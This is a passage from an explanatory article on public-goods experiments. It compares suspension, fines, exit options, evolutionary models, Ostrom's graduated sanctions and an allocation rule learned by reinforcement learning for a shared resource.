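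A single expulsion vote has a similar weakness because no threat remains after it. *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment* adapted Cinyabuguma and colleagues' 15-round game so that members could vote people out only once, after round five. In one version, they could also vote after round 10 on whether to punish those who remained, and the prospect of this vote raised contributions beforehand.

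### Suspension with a way back

Permanent expulsion removes a person who might have contributed after a warning. In *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma*, Solda and Villeval (2020) tested suspensions of one to three rounds, after which people rejoined the same group. Groups of four started each of 20 rounds with 80 units in a common account, and each person could take up to 20. Every unit left in the account paid 0.4 units to each member, so the incentives were the same as in the token game with twice as many tokens. Any two members could suspend another. A suspended person got 10 units a round, half of what each member would get if everyone took 20.

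| Rule | Average taken, out of 20 | Average payoff, everyone | Average payoff, members not suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suspension | 16.9 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| One round | 10.1 | 21.6 | 24.8 |
| Three rounds | 5.0 | 22.6 | 26.2 |
| Members vote on one to three rounds | 7.3 | 22.5 | 26.2 |

The first column covers groups with at least three active members, because cooperation is no longer worthwhile with fewer. Longer suspension led people to take less, but no rule changed the average payoff significantly. The gains from cooperation roughly equalled the losses from suspensions and smaller groups. Suspension mainly shifted income towards cooperators.

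If the others take nothing, a person who takes 20 units gains 12 in that round and loses 22 in the next if suspended for one round. One round of suspension would therefore deter anyone with a δ above 0.55 if it were certain. But suspension needed two votes, so it wasn't certain, and people still took half of what they could when suspensions lasted one round.

In the first round, people took 12.2 units without suspension and between 6.8 and 7.7 with it. The length of the suspension made no significant difference in that round but mattered later, once people had seen the rule applied. Solda and Villeval contrast this with a 2015 experiment by Neuhofer and Kittel, in which the severity of the penalty already mattered in the first round. Neuhofer and Kittel also found that permanent exclusion had a stronger effect than exclusion for one round.

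People's behaviour after a suspension depended on whether the rules or the group had set its length. When the rules set it, people suspended for three rounds took less on their return than those suspended for one. This difference was smaller when members chose the length. People given three rounds when the group could have chosen one were more inclined to retaliate by voting against others, while those given a short suspension when a longer one was available were more forgiving. A group that wants a person back may therefore benefit from visibly choosing the shorter suspension.

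### Fines between members

A fine keeps the offender in the group and contributing. Fehr and Gächter let members pay to reduce one another's earnings after seeing what each had contributed. Maier-Rigaud and colleagues, summarising such experiments, report that contributions rise almost to the maximum, but earnings do not rise significantly once the cost of the fines is included.

Fines reduce earnings most in the early rounds, so whether they raise earnings overall depends on how long the game lasts. Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton showed this in 2008 by comparing games of 10 and 50 rounds. In the 10-round games, groups with fines never earned as much on average as groups without them, and in all but two rounds they earned less than they would have if nobody had contributed. Over 50 rounds, groups with fines earned more than groups without them, because contributions stayed high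 and members seldom had to fine anyone.

In most of these experiments, everyone receives new tokens each round, so a fine today does not reduce what its target can contribute tomorrow. Gürerk, Rockenbach and Wolff (2010), in *The effects of punishment in dynamic public-good games*, let wealth carry over between rounds instead. Groups of four started with 20 tokens each and played 20 rounds with a return of 0.4. In each new round, people could contribute whatever they had at the end of the last one plus 2 tokens, and only their final wealth counted. A small fine cost the person who imposed it about a third of what it took from its target, and larger fines cost proportionally more.

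Carrying wealth over also changes the incentive to free ride, because a contribution makes the others richer and able to contribute more later. Suppose three people start with 20 tokens each, each contributed token returns 0.5 tokens to every person, and two of them contribute everything in each of three rounds regardless of what the third does. The third person ends with 80 tokens by always free riding, but with 90 by contributing everything in the first two rounds and free riding only in the last.

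| | Without fines | With fines |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wealth contributed, round 1 | 43% | 37% |
| Share of wealth contributed, round 18 | 17% | 41% |
| Growth of wealth per round, early | 26% | 5% |
| Growth of wealth per round, round 18 | 6% | about 20% |

Fines stopped the decline in the share of wealth that people contributed, but destroyed 62 per cent of the gains from cooperation. Groups with fines were poorer at first and caught up in the second half of the game, but by the end they were not significantly richer than groups without fines. They contributed larger shares of less wealth, so the amounts they contributed never differed significantly from those of groups without fines. In some groups, members fined each other into poverty and did not recover. Gürerk and colleagues suggest that a few more rounds might have put the groups with fines ahead, since their growth was still rising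 near the end.

### Walking away

Contributors who cannot remove a free rider may still be able to leave. Nosenzo and Tufano (2015), in *Entry or Exit?*, separated the freedom to stay out at the start from the freedom to leave after seeing what a partner has done. Pairs played a public-good game once. Each person had 20 tokens, and each token was worth 3 points to its owner if kept or 2 points to each of them if contributed. If neither contributed, each got 60 points, and if both contributed everything, each got 80.

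In the entry version, people first chose whether to play or take 61 points. In the exit version, they contributed first, saw each other's contribution and then chose whether to confirm or withdraw. If either person declined to play or withdrew, both got 61 points. Contributions averaged 22 per cent both when everyone had to play and in the entry version, and 47 per cent in the exit version.

The exit option worked because leaving hurt a free rider but did little or no harm to the person who left. Someone who contributes 20 tokens when their partner contributes 10 gets 60 points by staying and 61 by leaving, while the partner's payoff falls from 90 to 61 if they leave. People who had contributed more than their partner left in 80 per cent of cases, and those who had contributed the same or less stayed in 90 per cent.

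However, at least one person left in 76 per cent of the pairs. The 47 per cent figure measures what people offered, and most of those offers never produced any of the good. The exit rate may be high partly because pairs met only once, so nobody could learn from a first withdrawal.

The entry option failed even though cooperators were more optimistic than free riders about meeting another cooperator. This optimism hardly affected who entered, although Nosenzo and Tufano had expected it to draw cooperators into the game and leave free riders outside. With an outside payoff of 70 instead of 61, only half of the participants entered, and their contributions were still 22 per cent.

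### When an outside option helps

An outside option affects both how much a free rider has to lose and whether contributors will carry out a threat. In the token game, suppose that anyone who leaves the group, or whom the group removes, gets *z* tokens a round and nothing from the pot. A free rider gains 6 tokens now and then gets *z* instead of 16, so the threat deters people with

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{6}{22-z}.$$

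The three contributors get 12 each if they put up with the free rider, so they would leave in response only if *z* is greater than 12.

| Payoff outside the group, *z* | 4 | 10 | 13 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest δ at which losing the group deters a free rider | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | none |
| Would the three leave rather than put up with a free rider? | no | no | yes | yes |

A better outside option makes the contributors' threat to leave more credible, but it also makes exclusion a weaker punishment for the free rider. In this example, the threat is credible and deters free riding only when *z* is between 12 and 16 and people are patient. If the contributors can instead expel the free rider and stay together, a poor outside option is better for them because it makes expulsion a harsher punishment.

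In *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games*, Chen, Zhou and Wang (2022) used theory and computer simulations to study players who can sit out a round and come back, and who copy strategies that earn more. In the main example, three players gain 0.4 each when all contribute and nothing when none do. A lone free rider gains 0.93, and a player who sits out gets 0.1. Almost all players ended up cooperating, but cooperation stayed low if players could not sit out, or could sit out but met only once.

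The successful strategies punish a free rider with one round in which nobody contributes and one in which everyone sits out, and then resume cooperation. Including the round of free riding, the free rider gets 0.93 + 0 + 0.1 = 1.03 over three rounds, less than the 1.2 from cooperating throughout. A single round without contributions would not be enough, since the free rider would get 0.93 over two rounds, more than the 0.8 from cooperating.

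Two rounds without contributions would deter free riding slightly better than one such round followed by a round of sitting out. But the players in this model react only to the previous round, so they cannot tell whether they are in the first or second round of a collapse. Sitting out in the second round distinguishes it from the first, so players can punish for exactly two rounds and then start contributing again. The benefit of opting out therefore depends partly on the players' short memories. People who can count rounds or keep a public record could punish for two rounds without opting out.

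The outside payoff also has a ceiling, as in the token game. For a group of *n* in which each contribution *c* is multiplied by *r*, these strategies are in equilibrium only if sitting out pays at most

$$\frac{2n+1}{n}\,rc-3c.$$

In the main example this limit is 0.27, two thirds of the gain from full cooperation. Above it, a player does better by free riding and then spending a round outside than by cooperating.

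### An allocation rule learned by a computer

In the experiments above, the players or a human manager carried out the penalties. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, instead gave the task to a computer program that controlled access to a shared resource. Four players depended on a pool of 200 units. Each round, the program gave units to the players, who each kept some and returned the rest. Returned units grew by 40 per cent, but the pool could never exceed 200 units and could not recover if it fell to zero.

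A full pool can provide about 57 units a round indefinitely if the players return the other 143. One player can keep it full as well as four can, so a rule that drives out three of them need not reduce the total, though it makes the division very unequal.

The researchers first tried three rules of their own, each with 40 groups. Equal shares gave free riders no reason to return anything, and the pool usually collapsed. A proportional rule gave each player a share that matched their part of what the group had returned in the previous round. A player who returned nothing then received nothing and had nothing to return in later rounds, which had the same effect as permanent expulsion. At least one player lasted all 40 rounds in 60 per cent of these games, but no game kept all four. A mixture of the two rules kept all four players to the end in 30 per cent of games and lost all four in the rest.

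To find a better rule, Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how earlier participants had played. They then used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to develop a program that maximised the total these simulated players kept. New groups of people playing under the resulting rule kept about 150 per cent more than under the proportional rule, and their shares were more equal. The Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality, was just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4.

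The learned rule typically gave a free rider nothing for one to five rounds and then made a generous offer to draw them back. It was stricter when the pool was low and shared more equally when the pool was nearly full. Under the learned rule, all four players lasted to the end in roughly 36 per cent of games, only slightly more often than under the mixed rule. Its advantage was therefore larger in the total that people kept than in how often the whole group stayed to the end.

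Koster and colleagues then wrote a simpler rule with the same pattern. If the pool holds *R* units, the program shares a fraction

$$w=\left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

of it equally and the rest in proportion to what players last returned. With 180 units in the pool, only 10 per cent goes out in equal shares. With 190 units it is 32 per cent, and with 200 it is everything. Excluded players thus get a useful amount again only after the others have rebuilt the pool.

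In a second experiment, this simple rule did as well as the learned one, with less inequality, and both beat the proportional rule. Retraining the program on the new data gave a rule under which players kept more than under the simple one, but less equally. Players strongly preferred the simple rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand. They had received a full explanation of it but knew only the general aim of the learned rule, so the comparison may partly reflect the explanation.

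In a final experiment, each game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. The same groups played three games, and the retrained rule beat the proportional one in all of them, by a widening margin. Inexperience alone is therefore unlikely to explain the earlier results. But the learned and simple rules both change how equally the program shares the pool as well as how long it excludes people, so the experiments do not show how much of the gain came from the short suspensions.

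### Graduated sanctions, and goods that nobody can close off

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that long-lasting arrangements for managing shared resources tend to start with mild penalties and increase them for repeated or serious offences. One case in her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) is a group of Japanese villages that shared mountain land for fodder, thatch and firewood. Village detectives patrolled the land and could demand cash or sake from anyone they caught breaking the rules. The village kept the illegal harvest, and offenders had to pay a fine to get their tools and horses back. The fine depended on how serious the offence was and how quickly the offender made amends. In the worst cases, villagers stopped dealing with the offender altogether or banished them.

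A person who took too much once could thus pay and remain a contributor, just as a participant in the laboratory could contribute again after a short suspension. Villagers could also lose far more than firewood, because those who were shunned lost neighbours, help and trade. The experimenters imitated these losses with a smaller endowment or a low payoff outside the group.

In all these cases, the group or its manager could exclude people from the resource. Cinyabuguma and colleagues say that expulsion cannot be applied to national defence or clean air, and Nosenzo and Tufano say the same of their entry and exit rules. If the pot in the token game were non-excludable, an expelled person would still get the free rider's 22 tokens every round, so anyone who wanted to stop contributing would try to get expelled.

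Leaving in protest would also lose its power over free riders if the good were something like clean air. In Nosenzo and Tufano's game, one person's exit cancels the good for both players. But a contributor who leaves a clean-air agreement takes away only their own contribution, and the free rider still benefits from everyone else's.

Timothy Cason and others observed spiteful behaviour in experiments that come closer to this situation, because people who opted out still benefited from the good. Participants could hurt them only by providing less of it, and Nosenzo and Tufano report that some did so at their own expense.
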